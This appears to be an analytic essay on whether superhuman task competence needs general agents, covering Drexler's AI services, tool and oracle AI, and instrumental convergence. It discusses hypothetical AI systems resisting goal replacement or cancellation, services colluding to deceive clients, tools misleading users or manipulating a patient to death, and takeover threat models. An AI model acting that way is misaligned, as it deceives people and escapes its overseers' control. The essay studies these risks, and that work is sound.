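# Whether superintelligent task competence requires general superintelligent agents

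## The question and its terms

In writing about artificial intelligence, "superintelligence" usually means a machine that out-thinks people at almost everything. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its usual form in 1966 by defining an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His definition is based on what the machine can do, but it assumes that one machine has all of these abilities. Many later writers also pictured the machine as an agent with aims of its own. Whether superintelligent ability requires such an agent is disputed.

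A simple argument linked superintelligent task competence to general superintelligent agents. People want every task done superbly, and only a general agent could do that, so someone must build one, preferably one that improves itself, since it could then pick up any skill it lacked. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed this hope in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), writing that superintelligence would be "the most important invention ever made" because it would conduct research with superhuman efficiency and so bring explosive progress in every scientific and technological field.

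In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) calls this reasoning the "classic motivation for building self-improving general-purpose superintelligent agents", which is to have systems that "can perform a full range of tasks with superintelligent competence". He argues, in the heading over the passage, that "General SI-level functionality does not require general SI-level agents", where SI stands for superintelligent, because automated AI research could supply a system for any task on demand.

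Drexler and proponents of the classic argument both want *superintelligent task competence*, which means performing a task far better than the best humans, whatever produces the performance. Drexler disputes the claim that only general superintelligent agents can provide it.

### Two tasks

Two tasks, far apart in kind, bring out most of what is in dispute.

One example is translating a book. The translator turns one text into another, without having to deal with anyone or change anything else along the way, and then the job is done. Extensive knowledge still helps. Knowing some geophysics, for instance, helps a translator produce a better translation of a geophysics textbook. Drexler expects that a superintelligent translation system could draw on psychology, philosophy, history and chemistry while spending all of its effort on the text.

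The other is running a two-year drug-discovery programme. The client names a disease and wants a compound worth testing in patients by the end. The work includes choosing a biological target, running thousands of laboratory tests, managing contracts and budgets, dealing with regulators and handling setbacks. Each round of work depends on the results of the last, so nobody can write out the whole plan on the first day. Drexler treats biomedical work of this sort as many different jobs, such as developing techniques, modelling biological systems, allocating resources and managing projects, with human oversight as part of the work. Whether these jobs can be done without a single mind in charge is much less obvious than it is for the book.

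### Tasks, services and agents

A *task* is a piece of work that someone asks for, with a stated result, such as translating a novel into Portuguese. A *bounded task* also has limits on time, on resources and on the outcome that counts as done. "Find a compound that blocks this enzyme, within two years and for under fifty million dollars, then stop" is a bounded task. "Cure cancer" is a task but not a bounded one, because it sets no limits on what the solver may spend or disturb.

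A *service* is an AI system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Examples include an online translator and a program that predicts whether a molecule will harm the liver, even if only another program uses its predictions. Drexler first defines a service more loosely, as any task performed for a client, but he takes these bounds to be typical of services, and his argument depends heavily on them.

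An *agent* is a system that chooses actions based on their consequences to reach a goal, adjusting as things change. A self-driving car that finds a new route when it meets a closed bridge is an agent. This definition is close to what the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith calls agentic planning in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which is making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. Carlsmith counts AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, as an agentic planner, but not thermostats or forest fires. He also excludes a language model that writes an excellent business plan merely in response to a prompt, because producing a plan is different from choosing outputs in order to bring something about.

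Agency of this kind comes in degrees. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines a thermostat that gets better and better at keeping a room at 68 degrees. First it has a better algorithm, then it controls the windows, and eventually it buys research and builds a mining empire to keep the room at that temperature. She thinks there is plenty of room on this scale for systems that make an outcome more likely without ever looking for new and strange ways to bring it about.

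A *general agent* is a single agent able to pursue goals across nearly all domains. The nearest familiar example is a capable adult, who can both negotiate a lease and study organic chemistry. The classic argument requires something similar, but at a level far beyond human ability. The word "single" matters because Drexler does not object to agents as such. His services include many agents, each stable and with its own job.

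But the boundary is less clear than the definitions suggest. Carlsmith sketches an automated chief executive built from separate systems: one predicts how a plan will affect earnings, another generates plans that the predictor rates highly, a third judges whether a panel of people would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth splits the chosen plan into sub-tasks. None of these systems has the goal of enriching the company, but together they plan like an agent, as their designer intended.

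People have also proposed getting the competence from systems that don't act at all. A *tool AI*, which Holden Karnofsky proposed in 2012, computes and displays information or plans and leaves the acting to people, as a route planner shows a route for a driver to follow. An *oracle* only answers questions, such as which of two compounds is more likely to be toxic. Both terms describe a system's output rather than its internal workings, and Carlsmith allows that a system that can only answer questions may still be an agent, planning which data to attend to and which lines of reasoning to follow.

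### Whose goals

Much of the disagreement is over what "goal" means. An *assigned goal* is one that a prompt or instruction sets, and it changes when the instruction changes. For example, a coding agent told to repair a website's login page will stop planning that repair if it is told to write the manual instead. Carlsmith allows for this case in a footnote, saying that a system can plan like an agent once it has a task but have no ongoing objective without one.

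A *persistent goal* is one that a system keeps from task to task and that its users didn't set and can't change by instruction. For example, a model would have a persistent goal if it inserted a recommendation to buy more computing power into its translations, drug reports and code, and continued after everyone had told it to stop. This is the relevant kind of goal when people worry about an AI having "its own goals".

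*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that many different final goals give reason to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Drexler recalls an example that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, gave him around 1990. A machine whose only aim is to play the best possible game of chess has a reason to convert everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. Drexler also quotes Nate Soares, who imagined a superintelligent system told to cure cancer and observed that the instruction did not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on.

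### Three properties that can come apart

The general agent of the classic argument combines broad competence, the ability to act on the world and correct course, and persistent goals. Familiar systems mix these properties quite differently.

| | Breadth of competence | Ability to act | Persistent goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | One game | Looks ahead and chooses moves, on the board only | None that reach beyond the game |
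| Translator | Very wide knowledge, one kind of work | None; it returns a text | None |
| Coding agent | Most software work and a good deal besides | Edits files, runs programs, reads the errors, tries again | Works to an assigned goal; whether training leaves others behind is in dispute |
| Human employee | Broad, with expertise in a few things | Wide, within the job and outside it | Many, nearly all older than the job |

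The chess engine's row is hard to classify. No instruction will stop it from trying to win unless someone rewrites the program, and that seems like persistence. But its aim doesn't extend beyond the game. Carlsmith makes this point about AlphaGo, a Go program that models only the Go board. However well such a program plays, it can't form a plan about its electricity supply.

More intelligence does not by itself widen a system's goal. In Drexler's example, Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it has received, and that would remain true if the system became far more intelligent. The system contains a great deal of knowledge about the world but does not use it to change the world.

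The properties can also occur together without much trouble, as they do in human employees. A translator may have ambitions and opinions that an employer can't change, and still deliver the book on time. So a long record of good bounded work doesn't show that the worker has no persistent goals. This is a difficulty with coding agents, which already combine broad competence with the ability to act, because nobody can tell from finished work alone whether they also have persistent goals.

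### Three senses of "requires"

The claim that superb performance requires an agent with goals can have at least three meanings, and people on the same side of the argument often mean different things by it.

"Requires" can mean that the competence logically can't exist without goals, because doing the task well is the same thing as pursuing a target. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, comes closest to this view. He defines an AI as "wanting" an outcome, "in the behaviorist sense", if it brings about that outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He makes no claim about what the wanting is like internally. A chess program that wins no matter how its opponent moves necessarily steers the board towards checkmate. On this definition, success at long tasks and wanting things are "two sides of the same coin", so finding one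 without the other would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising.

This may well be right, but it may settle less than it seems to. Paul Christiano, another researcher in the field, replied in the discussion of Soares's post on the Alignment Forum that if a system pursues X because of its prompt, a different prompt will change what it pursues. So an assigned goal already satisfies Soares's definition. Soares adds that a system is unlikely to end up with exactly the wants its makers intended, but that is a claim about what training does, and it doesn't follow from the definition. He says he offers even less argument for it.

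A requirement *by training* is a weaker claim. Competent systems without persistent goals could exist, but the methods that produce the competence also produce the goals. Carlsmith compares this to making tables. If flammable wood is the cheapest material, people will end up with flammable tables, even though they would have paid just as much for fireproof ones. Similarly, he suggests, the efficient way to automate a wide range of tasks may be to train one planner with a broad picture of how the world works and then adapt it to each job, particularly where a job has little data of its own. Planning might also emerge in a system that its designers optimised only to predict text. A requirement of this kind holds for as long as these training methods are in use, and experiments can provide direct evidence about it.

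Agents could also be required *by competition*, meaning that goal-free systems are possible but lose out to agents. The essayist Gwern Branwen, whom Carlsmith quotes at length, argues that a customer of Google Maps wants to be at the destination without having driven there, and that advice about the route is a poor substitute. By the same reasoning, a drug programme that stops for a person to approve every experiment will fall behind one that doesn't. Branwen concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents. Unlike a requirement by logic, a requirement by competition could also hold in some industries and not in others.

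It matters which of these claims someone is making, because an answer to one may not address the others. A superb translator without goals would refute the logical claim for translation but would not affect the competitive claim about drug discovery. Carlsmith lists translation among the tasks that don't seem to need agentic planning, "at least at current levels of performance". Soares argues mainly from logic. Carlsmith gives most weight to usefulness, which for him includes both tasks that need planning and tasks that merely go better with it. He says it would be a substantial comfort to learn that strategically aware planners had no unique use. Drexler rejects the claims about both development and value. He argues that self-improving AI needn't turn into general agents, and that general agents would offer nothing that services couldn't. He also holds that superintelligent services will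 come before superintelligent general agents, or readily could, because a general agent that rebuilds itself would be harder to make.

Grace also worries about arguments that combine these reasons. Economic pressure, training and the theorems about consistent choice may each favour something that people call goal-directedness, but not necessarily the same thing. A market that rewards systems for carrying out a client's wishes doesn't obviously reward the single-mindedness that would make a system want control of everything.

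### Why the answer matters for catastrophic risk

The argument that AI might take over depends on AI having goals. Carlsmith contrasts a runaway agent with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to stop the cleaners. An agent whose goal people want to frustrate has a reason to stop them, since power helps with almost any goal. That reason is strong only if the goal outlasts the current task and has no natural end point. Grace observes that someone who cares most about winning her current timed chess game shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess. If superb performance requires only assigned, bounded goals, the takeover argument is missing a premise, although people could still use the AI services to do terrible things.

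Assigned goals can still be dangerous. Drexler describes a system with unrestricted internet access, told to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts, which might find that it can profit by betting against a company's shares and then crashing a power grid. A system with such an open-ended goal also has a reason to stop anyone from replacing that goal. If it succeeded, its goal would differ from other persistent goals only in having been assigned.

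## Drexler's case for general services without a general agent

Drexler argues that a general agent is unnecessary because a collection of services would be general as a whole. Some of these services would build new ones when the existing ones fall short. He calls the collection *comprehensive AI services*.

### From request to result

Suppose a publisher wants a novel in Portuguese. A conversational service takes the request, asks about anything unclear, such as whether the publisher wants Brazilian or European Portuguese, and turns the answers into a specification. The next step is to find a service that meets the specification.

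Drexler pictures a "task space" in which similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a region of the space, like a tile on a floor. Broad services are large tiles, and a gap between tiles is a task that no service can do yet. This is mainly a way of thinking, but he also suggests how engineers might build it. Neural networks already turn sentences, images and products into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and they give similar things similar vectors. A system could do the same for tasks and services. If q is the vector for the request and k is the vector for a service, a common measure of how well they match is their cosine similarity:

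cos(q, k) = (q · k) / (|q| |k|)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. In a space with many dimensions, it is close to 0 for almost any two random vectors, so a value well above 0 is informative. Drexler cites an algorithm that finds 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors within milliseconds on one processor. Alibaba used the algorithm to recommend products from a catalogue of billions.

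For Portuguese, the search finds a translator straight away. If the publisher wanted Faroese instead, the nearest match might be an Icelandic translator, which a development service could adapt with further training. If nothing is close enough to adapt, a broader development service chooses a design, gathers data and trains a new system. Drexler treats such a service as a large tile with a delay, since the first customer for a new task has to wait and pay for the training. He adds AI research services, which are slower and more expensive still, to look for new designs and training methods when the known ones fail.

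Before delivery, other services test the new translator, compare it with rivals and try to make it fail. After delivery, its mistakes inform the next version. One service translates Faroese and another builds translators, and neither needs the other's skill.

The collection could do every task even though no single member can. Having a system for each task doesn't require one system that does every task, just as every lock can have a key without there being a master key. People who want tasks done need only a system for each task.

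In Drexler's account, a development service creates a capability by building a system that has it. The service itself can stay the same and need not acquire the capability. The work also divides into jobs, such as choosing a design, collecting data and testing. Other development services build the development services, in a regress that he calls "loopy, not infinite".

Drexler relies partly on a definition to settle the harder question of whether AI services would together cover every task. He says that "comprehensive" means the same in his model as "general" does in "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), so anyone who thinks an AGI agent could do more has either misunderstood the model or thinks it unworkable. The argument therefore depends on whether the model is workable. Drexler thinks it is workable because he expects AI to become able to do all human tasks, including the tasks that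 make up AI research. That claim needs its own examination. If developers cannot specify some valuable task, or cannot train a service to do it, the collection has a gap that a general agent might fill.

### The drug programme as a set of jobs

The two-year drug programme is a harder test than the novel. Drexler's list of roles in biomedical work includes competitors, reviewers, physicians, patients, regulators and legislatures as well as the research jobs. A programme organised on his lines might go as follows.

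The client names a disease, and a conversational service helps define what would count as success. They agree that the goal is to find, within two years and for under fifty million dollars, one compound that blocks the chosen target in cells and leaves the liver unharmed in animals. Several planning services independently propose biological targets. Others look for flaws and find, for instance, that the heart also needs one promising target. The client's scientists choose from the proposals that pass this review.

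A laboratory service then gets an order to test 5,000 compounds by June within a set budget. It decides how to schedule the robots and which failed tests to repeat, so it is an agent, but its task ends in June. If no existing service can predict liver damage for this family of molecules, a development service trains a new one on the laboratory's results, and another service checks the new one's predictions on compounds that were not in its training data.

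In month fourteen, the best compound fails in animal tests, and a monitoring service reports the failure. The planning services propose options, such as altering the molecule or moving to another target, each with a projected cost and chance of success, and people choose again. This process needs a lot of continuity, which the laboratory records, the budget and the current plan can supply because each service reads them when it runs.

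Drexler thinks developers would naturally work this way. He finds it hard to imagine them treating all of biomedical research, or even cancer research, as a single task for one generic system to learn. Law and institutional rules already require human oversight of investment, experiments on living subjects and clinical use. AI can help with that oversight, for example by explaining what each proposal would mean for people.

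Developers also wouldn't have to define human welfare formally before starting. They built translation systems without a formal definition of translation, using training data and measures of quality to convey what they wanted. This reply works better for the separate jobs in a drug programme than for the programme as a whole, because there are millions of good translations to learn from and far fewer records of well-run drug programmes. The system must also detect when a result in month fourteen undermines an assumption from month two. The services model depends on separate services being able to do this, and whether they can is part of the dispute over whether hard tasks can be divided.

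### Why a service can be superb and still limited

In section 2 of his report, Drexler argues that definitions of superintelligence confuse learning ability with competence at tasks. People use "intelligent" for both, calling a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. But an expert who could no longer form long-term memories might still find brilliant solutions. AI developers routinely separate learning from performance by training a network with a learning algorithm and then releasing a fixed version to perform tasks. This is also true of reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The rewards shape the system during training, and the finished system works without them.

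A service can therefore keep improving without any copy of it rewriting itself. In Drexler's example, a fleet of a thousand self-driving cars gathers a given amount of driving experience in about a thousandth of the time one car would need. The developer trains a new version on all of that experience, tests that version and sends it out, spreading the cost over the whole fleet. This is a good reason to think that superb performance doesn't require self-modification. It is weaker evidence about goals, because a fixed version of a system could still have persistent goals.

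A good translator needs broad knowledge, and in section 21 Drexler uses Google's translation research to argue that such knowledge is not harmful in itself. One network learned to translate twelve language pairs with 278 million parameters (adjustable numbers), the same number as a network for a single pair, and came reasonably close to the best single-pair systems in quality. Sentences with the same meaning produced similar vectors inside the network whatever their language, which suggests that it represented some of their meaning. A later design, with 137 billion parameters, passed pieces of text to specialised sub-networks. As the systems grew, they still took in one text and returned another.

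Drexler calls it an open question how many other tasks are like translation in this respect. He expects broad knowledge in itself to be harmless in systems that drive cars or design a city's transport. But he thinks similar understanding would create enormous risks if autonomous corporations used it to maximise profit without constraint.

Writers on AI risk often treat powerful optimisation as a source of danger in its own right. Section 8 argues that for a bounded task the effect can run the other way. Engineers who optimise a racing car end up with a vehicle that can't carry a busload of passengers. Drexler makes the argument in words, but symbols make its conditions easier to see. Suppose that developers give each candidate system s the score

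score(s) = Q(s) − λC(s) − μE(s)

where Q is the quality of the work, C is the cost of the computing, E measures unintended effects on people, and λ and μ set how much the last two count. An ability that the task never uses adds nothing to Q and something to C, so optimisation tends to remove it. The same goes for planning that reaches far beyond the task. Stronger optimisation removes more of both, and Drexler says elsewhere in the report that optimised components will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination".

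The argument fails if λ and μ are zero, or if Q can rise without limit, as it can when Q is the money in an account. It also depends on which systems are cheap to make, and that has changed since 2019, when Drexler wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. Developers now train a *foundation model*, one large model that learns from broad data, and use it for translation, route planning and many other tasks, partly because that costs less than training a separate system for each. Pressure to cut costs then preserves abilities that any given task doesn't use. The same pressure can still limit effort, meaning the time and computing the model uses on a request, without removing those abilities.

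Drexler's services model is compatible with general foundation models because it describes what systems do for clients and leaves open how developers build them. One foundation model could provide a thousand services under different instructions and permissions. But sharing one model across services removes some of the safety that Drexler expected to get without extra work.

Section 19 discusses Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal. People usually cite it as a warning that a highly intelligent machine could have a terrible goal, but Drexler points out that the machine could just as well have a small one. Bostrom also argues that agents with different goals would tend to pursue the same five means: staying in existence, keeping their goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and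 acquiring resources. But he claims this only for "a wide range" of goals, not all of them, and his discussion assumes that the goals concern the future. A service that has to return a toxicity estimate by five o'clock would only lose time by trying to acquire a data centre.

How reassuring this is depends on the size of the task. Two years and fifty million dollars leave a good deal of room for scheming. A system whose only goal was to find the compound in time might benefit from a bigger budget, or from stopping the client from cancelling the programme in month six. A capable system has a reason to stay within its budget if overspending counts as failure, but a reason to get round the budget if it is only an obstacle to the goal. Drexler has the safer case in mind. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an overview of his later essays, he writes that finishing an assignment on time and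 on budget is not an open-ended objective, and that optimising it means using fewer resources. Only experiments can settle whether training actually teaches a system to treat the limits as part of its goal.

### Why many services need not form one agent

A group of services might behave like one powerful agent even if each service stays within its limits, but Drexler argues in section 6 that it is a mistake to assume that it would. He says this assumption has been widespread in informal discussions of AI safety.

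John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions must choose as though it were maximising the expected value of a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number. Drexler notes that these conditions are easy to meet. A system that does nothing meets them, and so does one that acts only once, because a single choice can't conflict with any other. A translator with superhuman knowledge could meet them without caring about the future of the world.

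A group can also fail to have a utility function even when every member has one. A standard example from voting theory shows how. Three services rank three research plans:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service A | x | y | z |
| Service B | y | z | x |
| Service C | z | x | y |

If a group of agents votes on three plans in pairs, x can beat y, y can beat z and z can beat x, each time by two to one. A utility function for the group would then need u(x) > u(y) > u(z) > u(x), which is impossible. Drexler points out more generally that there is no canonical way to add up the utilities of different agents. He also notes that rational agents can interact in ways that leave some of them worse off than they could have been and none better off.

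This disunity is useful to a client. One service can propose a plan while another tries to find flaws in it, and the client can question each separately, which wouldn't be possible if they were really a single agent.

The services might still collude to deceive the client, though Drexler thinks such collusion is fragile (section 20). It becomes harder as the number of services grows, as their training and information differ more, and when any one critic can expose the others. It is harder still if each service answers a question once and keeps no memory of it, because a fixed function can't negotiate. Some of these conditions are easy to arrange, but diversity may not be if the proposer and the critic are copies of the same foundation model. Drexler lists similarity among the things that help collusion.

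Drexler's argument shows that a group of services need not be an agent, but it doesn't rule out a group that is one, such as Carlsmith's automated chief executive.

Section 26 uses engineering design to test whether planning can be separated from agency, which may seem especially difficult because a plan is a way of getting something done. If a city wants a bridge, one service discusses the wishes and sketches of the city's engineers, and another turns the result into technical specifications. The core of the system then generates possible designs, simulates each one and scores it against the objectives and constraints. Useful pieces go into a library for later projects. Other services criticise the designs that pass, people choose among them, and somebody else builds the bridge.

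Drexler admits that such a system fits the classic description of a dangerous one, because it models the outside world, makes plans and talks to people. He replies that none of its parts has the job of improving itself or of steering the state of the world. The generator's task ends once it has produced designs. He adds that a general agent would have to do all the same work internally, and that hiding the work doesn't make it simpler.

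Dividing the work into proposing, criticising, choosing and executing provides protection, since a plan is only a document until somebody acts on it. But the protection depends on how well people choose. If the city approves every design without reading it, the people in the process no longer contribute anything, and competition may push clients to do this.

### Intelligence as a resource

Drexler (2025) restated the case in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* to take account of language models. He revised the essay in January 2026 and renamed it *The Resource Frame*. The new title refers to a contrast between thinking of AI as a creature with its own aims and thinking of it as a pool of abilities that people can shape and combine.

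Drexler argues that AI systems and animals are selected for different things. Evolution works on whole organisms, and an organism that fails to keep itself alive leaves no descendants, so survival underlies every ability that animals have. AI developers select parameters, designs, training procedures and datasets for task performance, not for the system's own survival. Drexler therefore expects AI systems to show what he calls *responsive agency* by default, meaning that they apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or a role. He compares AI development to the breeding of domestic animals, which people selected for usefulness and pleasant behaviour, often at the expense of their ability to live in the wild. This comparison leads him to worry most about systems that please people in ways that damage their judgement and independence.

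The first title overstated the argument, and Drexler has since acknowledged that it "drops important qualifiers". Language models learn from text by people who value their lives and pursue power, so they can reproduce that behaviour when the context calls for it. He also names reinforcement learning in interactive environments, designs that maintain goals over time, and economic pressure as possible sources of goal-directed or self-preserving behaviour. He calls such behaviour *contingent agency* because it comes from particular conditions that developers can change, whereas an animal's drive to survive is foundational.

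The distinction helps more with deciding what to do about a problem than with deciding whether there is one. If a model picks up a goal by accident in training and no instruction removes it, the goal persists, whatever the developers were selecting for. Drexler says learned patterns are easier to modify than foundational drives. That may be true, but it is an empirical claim, and the contrast with evolution is only indirect evidence for it.

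Drexler's later essays also put more weight on organisation. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes "agency architectures" modelled on how institutions carry out large projects. Planning teams produce alternatives, decision-makers choose among them, operational units carry out bounded tasks with set budgets, and monitors report problems so that the plans can change. He observes that people have sent spacecraft to the Moon this way, although no single person understood everything and no unified agent controlled the whole project. Drexler contrasted an earlier version of the idea, which he called open agency, with a single agent that has internal goals and plans and also carries out the actions.

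In 2019 Drexler relied heavily on optimisation to keep a service within its task, expecting it to strip out irrelevant abilities. In *The Resource Frame*, the systems that act instead have limits "in authority and resources, not capability". That suits foundation models much better, because a client can restrict what a model may spend or access without making it less capable.

One weakness of the comparison with institutions is that the members of a space agency are themselves general agents with persistent goals. Their record is good evidence that an organisation can get bounded work out of such agents, which is encouraging if AI systems turn out to have persistent goals too. It is weaker evidence that an organisation could manage without general agents, because engineers notice when a plan leaves something out and use whatever they know to fill the gap, without being told to.

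### What Drexler concedes

Drexler's services already include many agents, and he doesn't predict that people will refrain from building them. He says "there is no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents. Services that can build any system can build dangerous ones, including the self-modifying general agent of the classic argument, and he accepts that they would make such an agent easier to build. He thinks someone will probably build AGI unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to. People may also deliberately build adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, and he says these present particularly difficult problems.

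Drexler claims that general agents are unnecessary, not that nobody will build them out of curiosity, ambition or malice. He hopes that by then the rest of the world would have superintelligent advice and security services to defend itself with. This requires that the services come first and that the defenders use them. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he assumes a good outcome and works backwards to what it would require, a method he calls conditional analysis. He also says there that unified agents "may be developed".

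In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler argues that his opponents must prove that all sufficiently capable AI develops dangerous autonomous agency, while he need only prove that some designs and development paths keep capable systems bounded and steerable.

One clear counterexample would refute the claim that competence logically requires goals. But the claims about training and competition allow for exceptions, so their proponents can accept that safer designs exist. To answer them, Drexler would have to show that developers can find these designs at a tolerable cost and will choose them. He gives reasons to expect this, such as the advantages of testing components separately, but showing that safer designs exist doesn't establish it.

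### Bounded parts and an unbounded whole

A system can be unbounded even if each of its parts is bounded. If every task costs at most r dollars, then n tasks cost at most n × r dollars, which limits the total only if something limits n. For example, a drug company might have a standing rule that whenever one programme ends, two more begin. Each programme finishes on time and within its budget, yet the number of programmes doubles every two years, and so does the company's need for laboratories and computers. The growth comes from the rule for starting programmes and not from a goal of any service, so an inspector who examined the services one at a time would miss it.

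Drexler doesn't rely on this inference, and several of his remarks count against it. In section 11.7 he says that stable, optimised components can implement fully general mechanisms, so some arrangements of them could behave badly in unexpected ways. In section 14.8 he warns that connected services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour. He takes this possibility seriously partly because evolution produced powerful agents from much simpler ancestors. He asks for research on designing stable, transparent systems, and for research on agents so that designers can recognise the behaviour they need to avoid.

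Drexler is optimistic because he thinks it is easier to avoid bad behaviour in a system of stable components than to confine a self-modifying agent that may be working against its makers. He also expects developers to see small failures before large ones and learn which arrangements to avoid. This is plausible for faults that appear early and inside one company's system. It is less convincing for faults that appear only at a large scale, or for services that belong to many companies, where no developer sees the whole arrangement.

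The system of AI services as a whole also tends towards the five means on Bostrom's list. Drexler calls these tendencies *tropisms*, after the way a plant turns towards light without planning to. Services that are useful and cause no disruption stay in operation. Security services protect other services from tampering. Competition improves the technology, and research makes the systems more intelligent. Services that people value gain resources, as do services that steal. The world economy already shows the same tendencies, and Drexler thinks it would be misleading to say it has a will.

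Drexler has a good point, because a tropism doesn't plan, and an economy won't pretend to be harmless while it waits for a chance to escape control. But a system can be hard to stop without having a will. If hospitals, banks and power companies all depended on the same web of services, people would find it very hard to switch those services off.

Agency and open-endedness can enter a system of services separately, as the drug programme shows. Suppose the client stops choosing between plans and installs a service that always picks the one most likely to succeed. The programme now proposes and criticises plans, chooses one, carries it out and corrects itself without human involvement. The client has changed only one part, but the programme as a whole is now an agent, though a bounded one because it still has a budget and a finishing date. If the client then tells it to keep finding drugs for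 as long as the money lasts, and to fund the search from the profits, it no longer has a finishing date and its budget grows with every success, even though each laboratory order still ends in June.

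## Systems that only predict or advise

Drexler replaces the general agent with many services that together have its competence. Other researchers would keep that competence in one general system but give it no goals. Such a system might have enough knowledge to plan a whole drug programme, but it would only answer questions, and people would decide what to do with the answers.

### Karnofsky's tool

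Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this kind of system in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that expected advanced AI to be an agent and worked on how to give it good goals. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (Karnofsky, 2012) uses Google Maps as its model, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and search again, and the program isn't built to trick anyone into accepting it.

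Karnofsky divided the work of an AI into two steps. The first is to compute which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data. In symbols, the program finds

a* = the action a that maximises U(f(a, D))

where D is the data, f predicts the outcome of each action, and U scores that outcome according to what the user asked for. In the second step, a tool displays a*, along with its likely consequences and some good alternatives, while an agent carries a* out. If programmers can write the first step separately, they can attach either ending to it. Karnofsky thought that they could do this with most or all modern software. IBM's Watson, for example, answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could simply have shown its top candidates and their scores.

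He contrasted this with the usual picture of an oracle, an agent with its own aims that people had locked in a box. A tool has no aims of its own to contain. The program maximises a score, but only over a list of possible actions, and neither step is an instruction to make that score high in the real world.

Karnofsky also answered some objections. If a tool needs more data, it can print a recommendation to collect it. In the drug programme, it would list the compounds worth testing and explain what each result would reveal, and the laboratory would wait for a scientist's order. If people want a better tool, they can run it through a fixed number of rounds of self-improvement, and the result will still be a tool. Someone who builds an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals is already ignoring ordinary caution and is unlikely to use a theory of safe goals. Karnofsky concluded that the remedy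 for such people was security.

### What a strong planner needs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute, thought the two-step program left out most of the difficulty. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), he listed four components that nobody had explained. The program has to understand what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, find a good plan without checking every possible one, and explain the plan to the user.

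Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to show how much the planning component involves. The cube has about 43 quintillion positions. Predicting and scoring are trivial, because anyone can follow a proposed solution and count the moves. But it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a computer method that solves every position in 20 or fewer. People got these results by studying the structure of the problem and inventing new algorithms. Yudkowsky inferred that a planner able to beat humanity at such problems would have to do original computer science and write its own code. He thought it unlikely, though not impossible, that anyone could build one without self-improvement.

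This is a good reason not to picture a superhuman tool as a faster Google Maps, but it doesn't show that the tool would have persistent goals. A planner can work on finding a better search method as a sub-problem and stop once the plan is ready.

The argument is a stronger objection to Karnofsky's hope that people could see how a tool reached its conclusions. If Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, recommends moving a pawn, the full explanation is a search through billions of sequences of moves. A tool in the drug programme might recommend a protein that no chemist can confirm will fold into the right shape, so the client would have to take the advice on trust.

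Designers might respond by having the program also choose explanations that users will understand. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur, to show how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system replies that death is certain and close. The patient commits suicide in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. A system that instead scores explanations by their results may choose a useful falsehood, and one that maximises the user's happiness may talk the user into taking drugs.

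Karnofsky's original program wouldn't behave like this, because it scores actions and displays the winner in a fixed way. The manipulation arises when the program also chooses its words by their effect on the reader. Even then, the example shows only that advice can be dangerous. The system's assigned goal was badly specified, and the next patient's question would replace it. If developers trained a system on millions of conversations to give answers with good effects, it might acquire a lasting tendency to steer people, but the example provides no evidence about training to support this.

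### When the best advice is to build an agent

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Tools want to become agents* that for almost any goal, an excellent planning tool would recommend turning itself into an agent with that goal. He reasoned that the best plan makes the best use of the client's resources, and that the AI is one of those resources. In the drug programme, the tool might calculate that scientists take two days to approve each of 75 rounds of tests, and that letting it place the orders would save 150 days.

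The recommendation might be much less obvious than that. Armstrong pointed out that a complicated plan could create an agent as a side effect, or lead people to consult the tool so often that it effectively made the decisions.

One commenter objected that a tool told to do a finite job and stop wouldn't create an agent, because the agent would keep acting after the job was done. Armstrong replied that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still turn the tool into an agent afterwards.

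Armstrong is right about this, and probably right that agents are often the most effective means. But his title claims more than his argument supports. A tool can rank a plan first without wanting it, just as a route planner can recommend a train without wanting anyone to take it. Armstrong added that the tool might mislead people about its plan, depending on how they had programmed its preferences, but this assumes it has the preferences in dispute. A client can also ask for the best plan that leaves every decision to people, and accept the 150 days. The hidden version is more worrying, because people can't reject an agent they haven't noticed in a long plan. Armstrong called his case a toy example and said the real question was how far it generalises.

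### How Scientist AI would work

Karnofsky said little about how a tool would make its predictions. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has been working on a detailed design called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a system for understanding the world without trying to change it.

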